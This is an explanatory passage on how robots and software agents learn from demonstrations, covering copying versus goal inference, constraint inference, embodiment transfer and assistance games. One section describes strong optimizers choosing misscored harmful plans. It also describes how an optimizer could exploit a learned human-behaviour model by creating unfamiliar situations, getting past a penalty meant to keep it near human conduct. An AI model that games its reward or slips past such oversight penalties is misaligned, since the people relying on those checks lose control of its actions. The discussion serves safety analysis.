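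*The direct perception hypothesis* argues that imitation is mainly for learning conventions. Physical causes limit how a person can use a tool for a given end, so an observer can often make sense of an unfamiliar use. Words, customs and rituals depend on a community's history, so an outsider has to copy them or be taught. Heyes gives the example of the "okay" sign, which works only if the thumb and forefinger touch.

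Adults copy useless steps even more than children do, although adults know more about causes. The social benefits of copying help explain this. Gelpi and Buchsbaum note that taking part in a ritual strengthens a person's ties to the group, even when the action has no physical effect.

A learner could infer the broader goal of doing things the way people here do them, but it would still have to copy them and decide how closely. The number of knocks matters and the choice of hand probably doesn't, but the learner can't tell that from one demonstration. Watching several people helps, because they will all knock three times but may use different hands.

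### Rules that nobody stated

People leave a lot out when they describe a task. Someone who asks for a parcel to be taken to the left room is unlikely to add that the carrier mustn't block the fire exit or push past colleagues. Carriers avoid these things out of habit, so recordings of them reflect rules that nobody wrote down. A learner that copies the recordings follows many of these rules automatically, while one that plans its own route from the stated goal may break them.

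In constraint inference, a learner tries to recover the rules so that it can plan freely without breaking them. In a method that Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry published in 2020, the learner already knows the goal. It works out what a noisily rational person would do if nothing were forbidden, then looks for anything that person would often do but the demonstrators never did. It adds the constraint that best explains the difference, recalculates, and repeats until another constraint would explain little more.

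In the corridor, going round the tile costs 0.2 steps more than walking over it. With β at 1, a person with no reason to avoid the tile would go round it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(0.2)) ≈ 0.45

and would do so on ten walks in a row with probability 0.45¹⁰, or about 0.0003. If the tile is off limits, the probability is 1. Ten detours therefore multiply the odds of a constraint by about 2,900. A learner that began by giving the constraint a probability of 1 in 1,000 would now give it about 75 percent.

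This kind of inference can't recover a rule that the demonstrators would rarely have broken anyway. Suppose there is another loose tile beside the wall, and a person with no rule against stepping on it would do so in only one walk out of 100. Ten walks that miss the tile raise the odds of such a rule by only about 11 percent. If the learner later has a reason to walk along the wall, it will probably step on the tile. A copier that keeps to the demonstrator's path avoids both tiles without having to identify either.

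As with goals in inverse planning, the learner also can't infer a constraint that isn't on its list, however many detours it sees.

### The safety case for staying close to people

Unstated rules are one reason to keep a capable AI system close to human behavior. A strong optimizer with a slightly wrong goal may choose an action that no demonstrator would.

Suppose a learner can choose among 1,000 plans for delivering a parcel and scores all but one of them correctly. The exception is throwing the parcel down the corridor, which gets the highest score because it is fast, even though it breaks the contents. A learner that copies people never throws the parcel, because nobody does. A weak planner that considers ten plans at random comes across the throw 1 percent of the time, while a strong planner that considers all 1,000 chooses it every time. The strong planner does worse because it is more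 likely to find the plan with the wrong score.

Staying close to what people do has drawbacks. A copier inherits the demonstrators' faults, as the language models trained on insecure code did. It can also improve on the demonstrators only to a limited extent. If each demonstrator takes a wrong turn on one walk in ten, a copier that always chooses the most common action may take none, but it won't discover a shorter route that nobody has used.

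Groups of people get past this limit by copying selectively. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of experiments like the one with the wheel, concludes that a technique can improve without causal understanding if people copy the successful solutions. Somebody still has to try something new, and somebody has to judge whether it worked, which requires a goal. In Lille, the students tried new things, and the speed display let them judge the results.

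Developers try to get some of the benefits of both methods by letting a system optimize a score while penalizing it for departing from a model of human behavior. Michael Cohen and colleagues argued in 2024 that this safeguard can fail when the model is a learned predictor. Such a model is uncertain about what people would do in situations it has never seen, so it gives some probability to many actions. A strong optimizer can exploit this uncertainty by creating an unfamiliar situation.

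For example, suppose a rule forbids any series of actions to which the model assigns a probability below 1 in 10,000. In the ordinary corridor, the model gives throwing the parcel a probability of 1 in a million, so the rule prevents it. Now suppose the model gives knocking over the ladder a probability of 1 in 100. Its training data included no ladder lying across the floor, and in that situation it gives throwing the parcel a probability of 1 in 20. The two actions together have a probability of 1 in 2,000, so the rule allows them, even though a real person would have picked up the ladder.

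Cohen and colleagues' proof concerns an idealized predictor and a very capable optimizer. They acknowledged that the systems of the time were too weak to show exactly this failure. However, they fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the problem could plausibly matter in practice. They proposed a stricter principle, under which a system avoids anything the trusted person *might* not do. Such a system would probably have to stop or ask for help in many unfamiliar situations.

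### Conditions that favor each route

A task may meet conditions in both columns, in which case the learner has to weigh the likely cost of each kind of mistake.

| What varies | Copying the method is better when | Inferring the goal is better when |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of causes | The learner can't tell why the steps work | The learner can tell which steps matter |
| Feedback | Harm is rare or takes years to appear | Mistakes show at once |
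| Cost of a mistake | A failure is severe or irreversible | The learner can recover and try again |
| Form of the action | Other people expect a particular form | Any method that gets the result will do |
| Origin of the method | Many people have kept it after trying others | It may be one person's habit or error |
| Surroundings | They are much as they were in the demonstration | They have changed, and the learner knows how |
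| Quality of the goal | The inferred goal or score is untested | People have checked it in varied situations |
| Standard required | Matching the demonstrator is enough | The learner has to do better than the demonstrator |

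## When the learner cannot repeat the demonstrated actions

A learner may be unable to repeat the demonstrated actions because its body differs from the demonstrator's or because the environment has changed. A wheeled robot that watches someone sidestep a tile has no feet, and a program that watches someone pay an invoice may later have to use a redesigned payment page. Such learners need either a way to translate the demonstrator's actions into their own or a goal they can pursue directly.

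### Matching one body to another

Roboticists call the problem of translating a demonstrator's actions into ones the learner's body can perform the correspondence problem. Dautenhahn and Nehaniv (2002), in *The Correspondence Problem*, argue that nobody can identify imitation without assuming some mapping between the two bodies. The obvious mapping between two animals of the same species matches left arm to left arm and tail to tail, but somebody has to choose how a human hand maps to a two-fingered gripper.

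A learner can reproduce the results of a demonstration instead of the movements, but someone has to decide what counts as the same result. *Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms*, by Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues, describes a system that tracks blocks as a person moves them around a table. It ignores the person's arms and works out commands that let a different body have the same effect on the blocks. "The same effect" could mean moving a block the same distance, to the same spot on the table, or to the same place relative to the other blocks.

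Suppose a person slides a cup from the 10-centimeter mark on a table to the 30-centimeter mark, which leaves it 10 centimeters to the left of a plate. On the robot's table, the cup starts at 20 centimeters and the plate is at 60:

| What the robot matches | Where the cup ends up |
|---|---|
| Distance moved | 40 cm |
| Spot on the table | 30 cm |
| Position relative to the plate | 50 cm |

If both tables had started out alike, the cup would have ended up at 30 centimeters under all three rules, and the demonstration couldn't have shown which rule the person had in mind. The red door and the left room posed the same problem. Alissandrakis and colleagues chose the rule in advance and left inferring a rule from the demonstration to later work.

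After someone chooses a measure of similarity, the learner still has to find the actions that score best on it. According to *Metric-Based Imitation Learning Between Two Dissimilar Anthropomorphic Robotic Arms* (2020), behavioral cloning works here only if the two bodies are alike. Inverse reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the learner chooses its own actions, but it requires a lot of computation.

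### Converting hand motion into robot motion

The largest source of demonstrations by a body unlike the learner's is video of people using their hands, which contains no robot commands. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis call this kind of learning "implicit imitation", where the learner sees the situations the demonstrator passed through but has no record of the actions.

One solution is to estimate the person's pose and search for the robot joint angles that come closest to it. *DIRIGENt* (2025) describes this as minimizing the difference between the demonstrator's joints and the robot's. It also mentions the alternative of altering the video so that the person's demonstration looks like a robot's.

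Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, converted hand motion from 20,854 hours of video into motions for a robot. The video came from cameras that people wore while they worked in homes, shops and factories. Software located 21 points on each hand, and an optimization program turned these into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 movable joints. For the arm, they recorded how the wrist moved relative to its position at the start of each short sequence, so that movements of the person's head didn't matter. They then trained a vision-language-action model to predict the converted motions.

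A second round of training connected those motions to a real robot. It used about 50 hours of recordings of people and only 4 hours of recordings of the robot, all performing the same 344 tabletop tasks in front of matching cameras. Finally, people steered the robot through each test task, usually 100 times, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on these demonstrations.

The test tasks included separating one card from a deck, picking up fruit with tongs and moving liquid with a syringe. Without the second round, a score that gives credit for partly finished tasks rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000. Zheng and colleagues also fitted a formula to the model's error in predicting human motion on new videos:

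error = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

They define D as the number of hours, but that can't be right, because the formula falls below zero at about 3,000 hours and a squared error can't be negative. If D is in thousands of hours, the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, which is at least possible.

In another test, the model had one robot demonstration of a new task, along with 100 human demonstrations for each object. It folded a shirt in 88 percent of trials and unscrewed bottle caps in 55 percent. Models that had skipped either the large video collection or the second round of training failed. Zheng and colleagues call this one-shot transfer, which is a generous term because the model also had many human demonstrations and the second round had already included other kinds of folding.

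The conversion worked most consistently when it used joint angles. When the researchers removed the fingers and kept only the wrist, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. Fingertip positions helped with some tasks, but small errors could produce implausible joint angles.

The training also helped a robot with a quite different hand, which had three fingers and seven joints. After the researchers added recordings of that robot to the second round, its success rate on two tasks was more than 30 percentage points higher than without the human video.

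### Describing both bodies in the same terms

A second approach describes people and robots using only what they have in common. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, used 16 numbers for this, eight for each hand. Three give the hand's position, four give its orientation, and one gives how far open it is. For a person, they calculated the last number from the gap between the thumb and index finger:

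opening = (gap − closed gap) / (open gap − closed gap)

A hand's opening can be measured on a scale from 0 (closed) to 1 (open), with values outside that range set to the nearest limit. If the gap is 1 centimeter when the hand is closed and 11 when it is open, a person holding a parcel's edge with a gap of 6 centimeters has an opening of 0.5. A gripper can copy that by opening halfway. But if the person hugs the parcel against their chest, this measurement leaves out the arms and chest that are holding it.

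Even when datasets describe actions in the same format, their coordinate conventions need to be aligned. Some of the video collections treated down as positive and others up, and they attached different axes to the wrist. Ma and colleagues trained one model on 1,000 hours of video with these conventions aligned and another on the same videos without alignment, then fine-tuned both on robot demonstrations in simulation. Alignment raised the success rate from 72.0 to 77.5 percent in familiar scenes, and from 43.2 to 52.2 percent when the backgrounds and tabletops changed.

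Another comparison suggests that the hand motions contributed something beyond what the models learned from predicting future video. A model trained only to predict video succeeded in 13.0 percent of trials with new backgrounds, compared with 34.8 percent for a model also trained on hand motions for about half of the same footage.

In the largest experiment, published in November, they increased the human video to 50,000 hours. After fine-tuning on 50 robot demonstrations per task, the model succeeded in about 88 percent of trials in familiar simulated scenes, with or without human video. The video made a large difference when the scenes changed:

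| Hours of human video | New backgrounds | New backgrounds, lighting, clutter and table height |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 49.1% | 21.5% |
| 5,000 | 62.4% | 32.2% |
| 50,000 | 73.2% | 42.9% |

On a real two-armed robot, it helped in familiar scenes too. Across four tasks, including folding a towel and tidying a desk, the success rate rose from 57.5 to 87.5 percent. When the tablecloth, the lighting or both were changed, the rate rose from 2.5 to 67.5 percent. Each figure comes from only 40 trials, but the second increase is large, from 1 success to 27.

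In simulation, 5,000 hours of human video even led to better results than 5,000 hours of robot recordings, with success rates of 52.3 percent and 45.6 percent when the backgrounds were new. With 100 hours of each, robot data was slightly ahead. The researchers attribute the advantage of human video at 5,000 hours partly to the wider range of places and activities that people film.

The human videos and the robots also differ in camera views. Most of the videos came from a single head-mounted camera, while many robots have wrist cameras as well. In one version of the model, adding wrist cameras during fine-tuning lowered the success rate with new backgrounds from 46 to about 34 percent. The version used in the largest experiment lost only 2.5 points and recovered most of that after extra training on videos of people wearing wrist cameras.

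Both approaches still copy actions after translating them. If the person taps every cup twice before lifting it, the robot may learn its own version of the taps.

A correct translation can also fail physically. In *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) point out that two robots can receive the same movement command and behave differently. A hand with fewer fingers needs a different grasp to lift the same cup. Engineers then have to adjust the controls, the contact forces and the way the robot recovers from failures, and a success rate doesn't show how much of that work they did. Domae and colleagues sorted 21 groups of methods by the main work left to do on a new robot, and put none under safe stopping and recovery. They take this to mean that researchers have not yet made recovery a central problem, not that they have solved it.

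### Giving the robot a picture of the result

A third approach gives the robot a picture of the goal. RoboJEPA used such a picture to choose among predicted outcomes. Ma and colleagues instead trained a version of their model to produce actions from a goal picture, the current camera images and an instruction. They could take the goal pictures from the recordings, because a frame from a few seconds later, or from the end of the task, shows what the person or robot was about to achieve.

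They tested this version on 20 real-world tasks, ten easy and ten hard, without giving it any demonstrations of those tasks. All four models had the same 14,618 hours of robot data:

| Human video added | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 8% | 20.0% |
| 15,901 hours | 34% | 18% | 26.0% |
| 45,938 hours | 42% | 19% | 30.5% |
| 45,938 hours, with equal shares of human and robot examples in training | 31% | 27% | 29.0% |

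Ma and colleagues emphasize that the equal shares helped with hard tasks. But success on easy tasks fell by 11 points, so the overall rate was slightly lower. Results for individual tasks are erratic, with only ten trials each. The robot lifted a block in 80 percent of trials without human video, 30 percent with the most video, and 90 percent with equal shares.

After training on demonstrations of desk tidying, the same model put a roll of tape in the upper or middle drawer, depending on the picture. It also followed pictures that showed human hands, placing a notebook in the leftmost or rightmost slot of a rack. Ma and colleagues present these as individual examples and give no success rates.

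A picture of the finished task doesn't show which details matter. A photograph of a parcel in the left room may also show a clock on the wall, and the robot has to move the parcel there without trying to reset the clock. Someone also has to produce the picture before the task is done. For the simulated tasks, an image generator drew the result from the starting scene and the instruction, so the generator had to interpret the instruction.

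### Which row the user meant

Software can repeat a person's clicks exactly, but the same click may have a different effect the next time. Programming by demonstration aims to turn a user's example into a program that works on new data.

Suppose a user opens a list of invoices and clicks the third row. The user may always want row three, the newest invoice, or the invoice from a supplier called Alder. In a second list, these rules point to different rows:

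| Possible rule | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Row three | row 3 | row 3 |
| The newest invoice | row 3 | row 1 |
| The invoice from Alder | row 3 | row 5 |

A second example is most useful when the rules that fit the first one predict different clicks. If the user clicks row 1 in the second list, only "the newest invoice" still fits. If the newest invoice had been in row 3 again, the second click would have ruled out the Alder rule but left both "row 3" and "the newest invoice".

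The set of rules that fit every example so far is called a version space. Around 2000, Tessa Lau and colleagues used version spaces in SMARTedit, a text editor that learned repetitive edits from a user's demonstrations. A task with several steps can have many possible programs. If three rules fit each of five steps, there are 3⁵, or 243, combinations. When the choices are independent, the system can store the 15 rules instead of all 243 combinations.

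FlashFill, which Microsoft included in Excel 2013, applies a similar idea to spreadsheet columns. If a user types "Lovelace" next to "Ada Lovelace", the rule could be "take the second word" or "take the last word". If the next row contains "Mary Ann Evans", typing "Evans" rules out "take the second word". When several rules still fit, FlashFill ranks them and fills in the column with the highest-ranked one, so it can often work from a single example. The ranking has the same role as the prior in inverse planning, and it can be wrong in the same way.

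A strict version space discards any rule that conflicts with an example, so one misclick can eliminate the rule the user meant. Like inverse planning, it also can't find a rule that was never among its candidates, such as "the largest unpaid invoice".

### Replaying the steps or redoing the task

Today's computer-use agents, which read the screen and operate the mouse and keyboard, don't need a programmer to list the rules in advance. They can also use recordings in more than one way. Suppose a user records a payment that ends with a click on a "Pay" button, and the website later changes:

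| What the recording stores | The button moves | The button is renamed | A confirmation page appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position on the screen | fails | works | stops too early |
| The button's label | works | fails | stops too early |
| The goal, "pay this invoice" | agent must find the button | agent must recognize it | agent must read the page and confirm |

Replay is fast and predictable while the interface stays the same, but a redesign can easily break a long workflow. If each of 20 steps has a 95 percent chance of still working after a redesign, replay completes all of them only 36 percent of the time. An agent that could notice and repair nine in ten of these failures would finish about 90 percent of the time.

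Two systems from 2025 learn from recordings in different ways. LearnAct, for agents that operate phone apps, extracts written knowledge from people's demonstrations and retrieves what is relevant to a new task. Watch and Learn starts with online videos of people using computers. Because these videos don't include a record of the clicks, it trains a model to infer which action turned one screen into the next, then uses the inferred actions as examples.

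*Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a robot system that stores goals instead of steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model and Codex coding agent control the robot through software tools. The agent compares several successful demonstrations and identifies the subgoals they share. For each subgoal, it stores what should change, when the skill applies, a general strategy and a test of success.

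The agent calculates a new path and grasp from the current scene instead of replaying stored ones. It then carries out one stage and checks the result, after which it can continue, look again, change its plan or ask for another demonstration. In the invoice example, a comparable agent would check that the invoice was marked as paid before closing the page.

Nie and colleagues report an average success rate of 99.9 percent on four sets of simulated Libero tasks, and 92.4 percent on a version that changes the conditions in seven ways. These rates don't show how much of the success comes from storing subgoals, because the model itself is very capable. In the researchers' trials, it completed some tasks without any demonstrations, though not reliably enough for them to keep the resulting behavior.

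This flexibility takes time, because the agent has to observe, reason and call tools repeatedly. Nie and colleagues suggest letting a faster policy handle tasks the robot has already learned well. An office could similarly replay the recorded steps for a routine payment and use an agent only when the page no longer matches the recording.

### What to add to a recording

More recordings don't always make a user's purpose clear. If the newest invoice is at the top of the list in every recording, a program may learn to pay the invoice in the first row instead of the newest one, and then pay the wrong company once someone sorts the list by supplier.

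The user can prevent this by stating the goal in words, such as "Pay the newest unpaid invoice." This rules out the interpretation "pay the invoice in row one" without a second recording. The user should also say which details may vary, such as the supplier, the amount and the position in the list, and which must stay the same, such as the bank account used for payment. If the user doesn't say that the account must stay the same, an agent that finds it empty might use another one.

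Explaining any step that looks unnecessary also helps. If the user opened the supplier's page before paying, an agent can't tell from the recording whether the user was curious or checking the bank details. If the user adds a short note, such as "make sure the account number hasn't changed", the agent can tell that it should keep the check even if the supplier's page moves.

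## Combining copying with goal inference

A learner can copy the demonstrator's actions and also pursue the goal behind them. It can look for actions that score well on an inferred reward, with a penalty subtracted for behaving differently from the demonstrator. A larger penalty makes the learner copy more closely.

### A penalty for leaving the demonstrations

The learner first clones a policy, which estimates how often the demonstrators take each action. It then looks for the policy that maximizes

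average reward − β × divergence from the cloned policy

The divergence is the average of log(learner's probability / cloned probability) over the actions the learner takes. It is 0 when the two policies match, and it grows as the learner does more of what the demonstrators rarely did. The best policy is

P(action) ∝ cloned probability × exp(reward / β)

This β controls how strongly the demonstrations influence the learner, and it works in the opposite direction to the β of the noisily rational model. The learner copies the demonstrators when this β is very large, and chooses the highest-reward action among those the demonstrators might take when it is close to 0.

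Suppose the demonstrators go round the tile in the corridor on 95 percent of walks, while the inferred reward favors the straight path by 1 point. With β at 1, the detour has a weight of 0.95 and the straight path has a weight of 0.05 × e, or 0.136. The learner therefore goes straight with probability 0.136 / (0.95 + 0.136), about 13 percent. Other values of β give:

| β | Walks straight over the tile |
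|---|---|
| 100 | 5% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 28% |
| 0.2 | 89% |
| 0.1 | over 99% |

With β at 1, a learner that always goes straight earns 1 point but incurs a penalty of log(1 / 0.05), or 3.0, for a net score of −2.0. An exact copy of the demonstrators scores 0.05, and the policy that goes straight 13 percent of the time scores 0.08.

The right β depends on whether the reward or the demonstrations are more trustworthy. A high β protects the learner if the demonstrator is detouring around a loose tile that the reward leaves out, but it wastes effort if the detour is only a habit.

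If the cloned policy gives an action zero probability, that probability stays at zero, however high the action's reward. A learner whose cloned policy rules out jumping over the tile will never jump, even if jumping is quick and safe. Neural networks seldom output exactly zero, though. Suppose a network gives throwing the parcel a probability of one in a million. With β at 0.2, overestimating the reward for throwing by about 2.8 points makes throwing as likely as the usual action.

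### How people switch between the two

People also combine copying with goal inference, and how much they rely on each depends on the situation. Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty studied this with three slot machines that paid out colored tokens (*Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning*, 2019 preprint, published in 2020). Only one color was worth money at any time, and it changed without warning. On two thirds of the trials, participants watched a video of another person who knew which color was valuable; on the rest, they played the machines themselves. They could see the odds on every machine but not what the other person's tokens were worth, so they couldn't learn by watching that person win.

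One machine was unavailable on each trial, which made it possible to tell copying from goal inference. Suppose the machines have these odds:

| Machine | Blue | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| Middle | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| Right | 20% | 5% | 75% |

The other person has been choosing the middle machine, then picks the left one over it, which only someone who wants blue would do. If the left machine is now unavailable, a participant who has inferred this goal picks the right machine, which gives a better chance of blue than the middle one. A participant who copies picks the middle machine, because the other person chose it more recently than the right one.

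Charpentier and colleagues ran the task twice, with 30 people each time, and compared models by how well they predicted the choices of people whose data had not been used to fit them:

| Model | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference only | 68.3% | 67.9% |
| Copying only | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| Both, weighted by the reliability of each | 76.5% | 74.9% |
| Both, copying only the latest available action | 76.5% | 76.2% |

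In the third model, a strategy gains weight when it has been predicting the other person well and loses weight when its predictions become uncertain. In the first study, the average weight on goal inference was 0.60 when the odds were clear and the valuable color changed often. It was 0.47 when the odds were less clear and the color rarely changed, so people favored one strategy or the other but still used both.

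The researchers also compared how well the two single-strategy models predicted participants' choices in each condition. Goal inference did better whenever the odds were clear, and copying did better when the odds were unclear and the color was stable. This comparison is stronger evidence than the combined model's weights, because that model assumes the weights shift with reliability.

The researchers later devised a simpler fourth model because brain activity related to the reliability of copying appeared in the first study but not in the second. In this model, the observer infers the demonstrator's goal and, when that inference is unreliable, repeats the demonstrator's latest available action. The model predicted choices at least as well as the original model in both studies, but the researchers had seen both sets of data before they devised it.

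In both studies, the reliability of goal inference correlated with activity in the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and the left temporoparietal junction, a region involved in thinking about other people's minds. When the other person switched machines, activity rose in areas that help prepare movements. Activity related to revising the inferred goal appeared further forward in the brain. These correlations don't show that the regions control the choice of strategy. The researchers suggest testing this by stimulating or inhibiting the regions.

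In *Arbitrating Computational Models of Observational Learning*, Gonzalez and Chang question whether the models would work outside this experiment, since real social interactions change as people adapt to each other. The task was also unusually favorable to learning from others, because participants knew that the person in the video had full information.

*Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning* (Charpentier, Wu and colleagues, 2024) later examined a different choice, between learning from one's own results and from other people. Many participants weighted the two by their prediction errors, as the researchers had proposed, but others did not. Averaging across participants can therefore hide those who rely mainly on one strategy.

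### Giving each influence a fixed weight

An earlier model reproduces results from children and chimpanzees with weights that stay fixed during a task. Lopes, Melo and colleagues (2009), in *A computational model of social-learning mechanisms*, score each action by

λ_B × baseline preference + λ_E × end result + λ_I × inferred intention

The weights on the three scores add up to 1. The first score is a baseline preference for low effort. The second favors the quickest way to reach the final state in the demonstration. The third comes from inverse planning over a set of possible goals, which may include performing a particular action for its own sake.

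For example, if a demonstrator goes round the tile when crossing it would reach the left room just as well, the model infers that the goal is to reach the room by the detour. Suppose the baseline score is 1 point higher for the straight path, the intention score is 1 point higher for the detour, and the end-result score is the same for both. If λ_B is 0.2, the learner goes round the tile when λ_I is greater than 0.2. Unlike the formula with β, this rule always selects the action with the highest score.

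Lopes and colleagues simulated Horner and Whiten's puzzle boxes by changing what the learner knew. With the opaque box, the learner didn't know that it could use the front hole first, so it always used the top hole as well. With the clear box, the learner used the useless top hole more often as λ_I rose. A high λ_I gives behavior like the children's, and a low one behavior like the chimpanzees'. But the researchers set the weights by hand, so the model doesn't explain why children would care more than chimpanzees about the demonstrator's intentions.

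The model also reproduces the original head-touch result by assuming that the adult in the blanket could only use her head. This assumption expresses the rational-imitation account mathematically, so the model has the same difficulty explaining why the infants in Beisert's study copied a woman whose hands were plainly busy.

One of its predictions makes experiments harder to interpret. The researchers set λ_E to 0 and gradually raised λ_I in the head-touch task. The simulated learner first did nothing, then pressed the lamp with its hand, and finally used its head. In the middle range it appeared to be emulating, even though the end result had no weight of its own. If a child presses the lamp by hand, an experimenter therefore can't conclude from that alone that the child is ignoring the demonstrator's intention.

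### Cloning first, then improving

Robot developers can combine the two approaches by first cloning a policy from demonstrations and then improving it using a reward. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence that learned this way. The paper starts from the same penalized objective but replaces the reward in the exponent with the advantage, which measures how much better an action is expected to turn out than the earlier policy's average. This accounts for an action's later consequences in tasks with many steps.

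Their training method, RECAP, has three steps, which the developers can repeat:

1. The robot attempts the task. People label each attempt a success or a failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a heavy penalty for failure.
3. The policy trains on all the data, with each action marked "positive" if its estimated advantage is above a threshold and "negative" otherwise. On the robot, it receives the "positive" mark.

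The marks let developers improve the policy by supervised learning. Suppose 5 percent of the recorded walks go straight over the tile and the rest take a detour. If 90 percent of the steps over the tile and 30 percent of the detours have a positive mark, a policy that matches the positive examples goes straight with probability 0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3), or about 14 percent. As in the formula with β, this multiplies the earlier probability by a factor that favors better actions.

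Amin and colleagues tested the model on laundry, cardboard boxes and an espresso machine. Practice more than doubled successful completions per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. In a narrower test, the robot at first often folded a shirt with its collar facing the wrong way. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without corrections or new demonstrations, it succeeded 97 percent of the time. These are the developer's own figures.

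The reward came from people's success labels and the time taken, and was not inferred from the demonstrations. People also had to reset the scene between attempts, and the robot found new solutions mainly through randomness in its policy and human corrections. This is a practical form of the zero-probability problem, because practice can't reinforce an action that neither the robot nor a person tries.

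SAILOR, by contrast, infers its reward from demonstrations. In *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025) start with a cloned policy and let it practice. They then train a world model to predict the results of actions, and a reward model to give higher scores to states that look like the demonstrations than to states that look like the learner's own attempts. To act, the cloned policy proposes a sequence of eight actions. The system tries many small changes to the sequence in the world model, carries out the first action of the best version, and plans again. The researchers periodically train the cloned policy on the improved actions.

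On 12 simulated manipulation tasks, SAILOR did better than policies cloned from the same demonstrations. In tests with more data, cloning leveled off after about 100 demonstrations. Even with 200, about ten times as many as SAILOR used, it still did worse than SAILOR. SAILOR needed practice in the environment but no further human data.

A system that considers more plans might find some that the reward model overrates. Jain and colleagues tested this by having their system consider eight times as many candidate plans as in training, and performance did not fall. This is reassuring for small corrections to a cloned plan, but it doesn't show that the reward model would be safe to use in a wider search.

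The source of the reward also affects whether the detour is kept. If going round the tile takes extra time, success labels with a time penalty will tend to remove the detour, unless enough walkers fall during practice. SAILOR's reward will tend to preserve it because states on the detour look like those in the demonstrations, but neither system infers why the demonstrators went round the tile.

### Asking when the goals disagree

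The methods so far choose one reward or one weighting before they act. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues, proposed an alternative now usually called an assistance game. A person and a robot share a reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The robot assigns a probability to each candidate reward and chooses actions that do well on average across them. Because it is rewarded only for giving the person what they want, it can do better by watching, asking or waiting for more information.

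Suppose the robot is in the repainted corridor, where the red door is now on the right, and assigns a probability of 0.75 to "left" and 0.25 to "red". Delivering to the correct room earns 10 points, delivering to the wrong one earns 0, and asking deducts 1. Going left earns 7.5 points on average, while asking first earns 9, so the robot asks. If the probability of "left" were 0.95, going left would earn 9.5 on average and the robot wouldn't ask. Before the repainting, both goals led to the same room, so asking would only have lost a point.

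The person also has a reason to help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best behavior for someone acting alone isn't always best in the game. A slightly worse route may make the goal clearer, as in Ho's experiments on teaching.

The main weakness is that the robot's candidate goals must include the right one. Suppose the person wants the parcel delivered to the colleague who ordered it, who currently works in the left room. The robot asks, and the answer is "left". It rules out "red" and becomes certain of "left", the only remaining candidate. When the colleague moves to the right-hand room, the robot still delivers to the left one. It won't ask again because it calculates that no answer could change what it should do.

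Adding candidate goals helps only if somebody thinks of the right ones. The robot could also keep a "none of these" option that gains weight when the person's behavior fits every listed goal poorly, but this would give no warning here because the person's actions fit "left" perfectly until the colleague moves.
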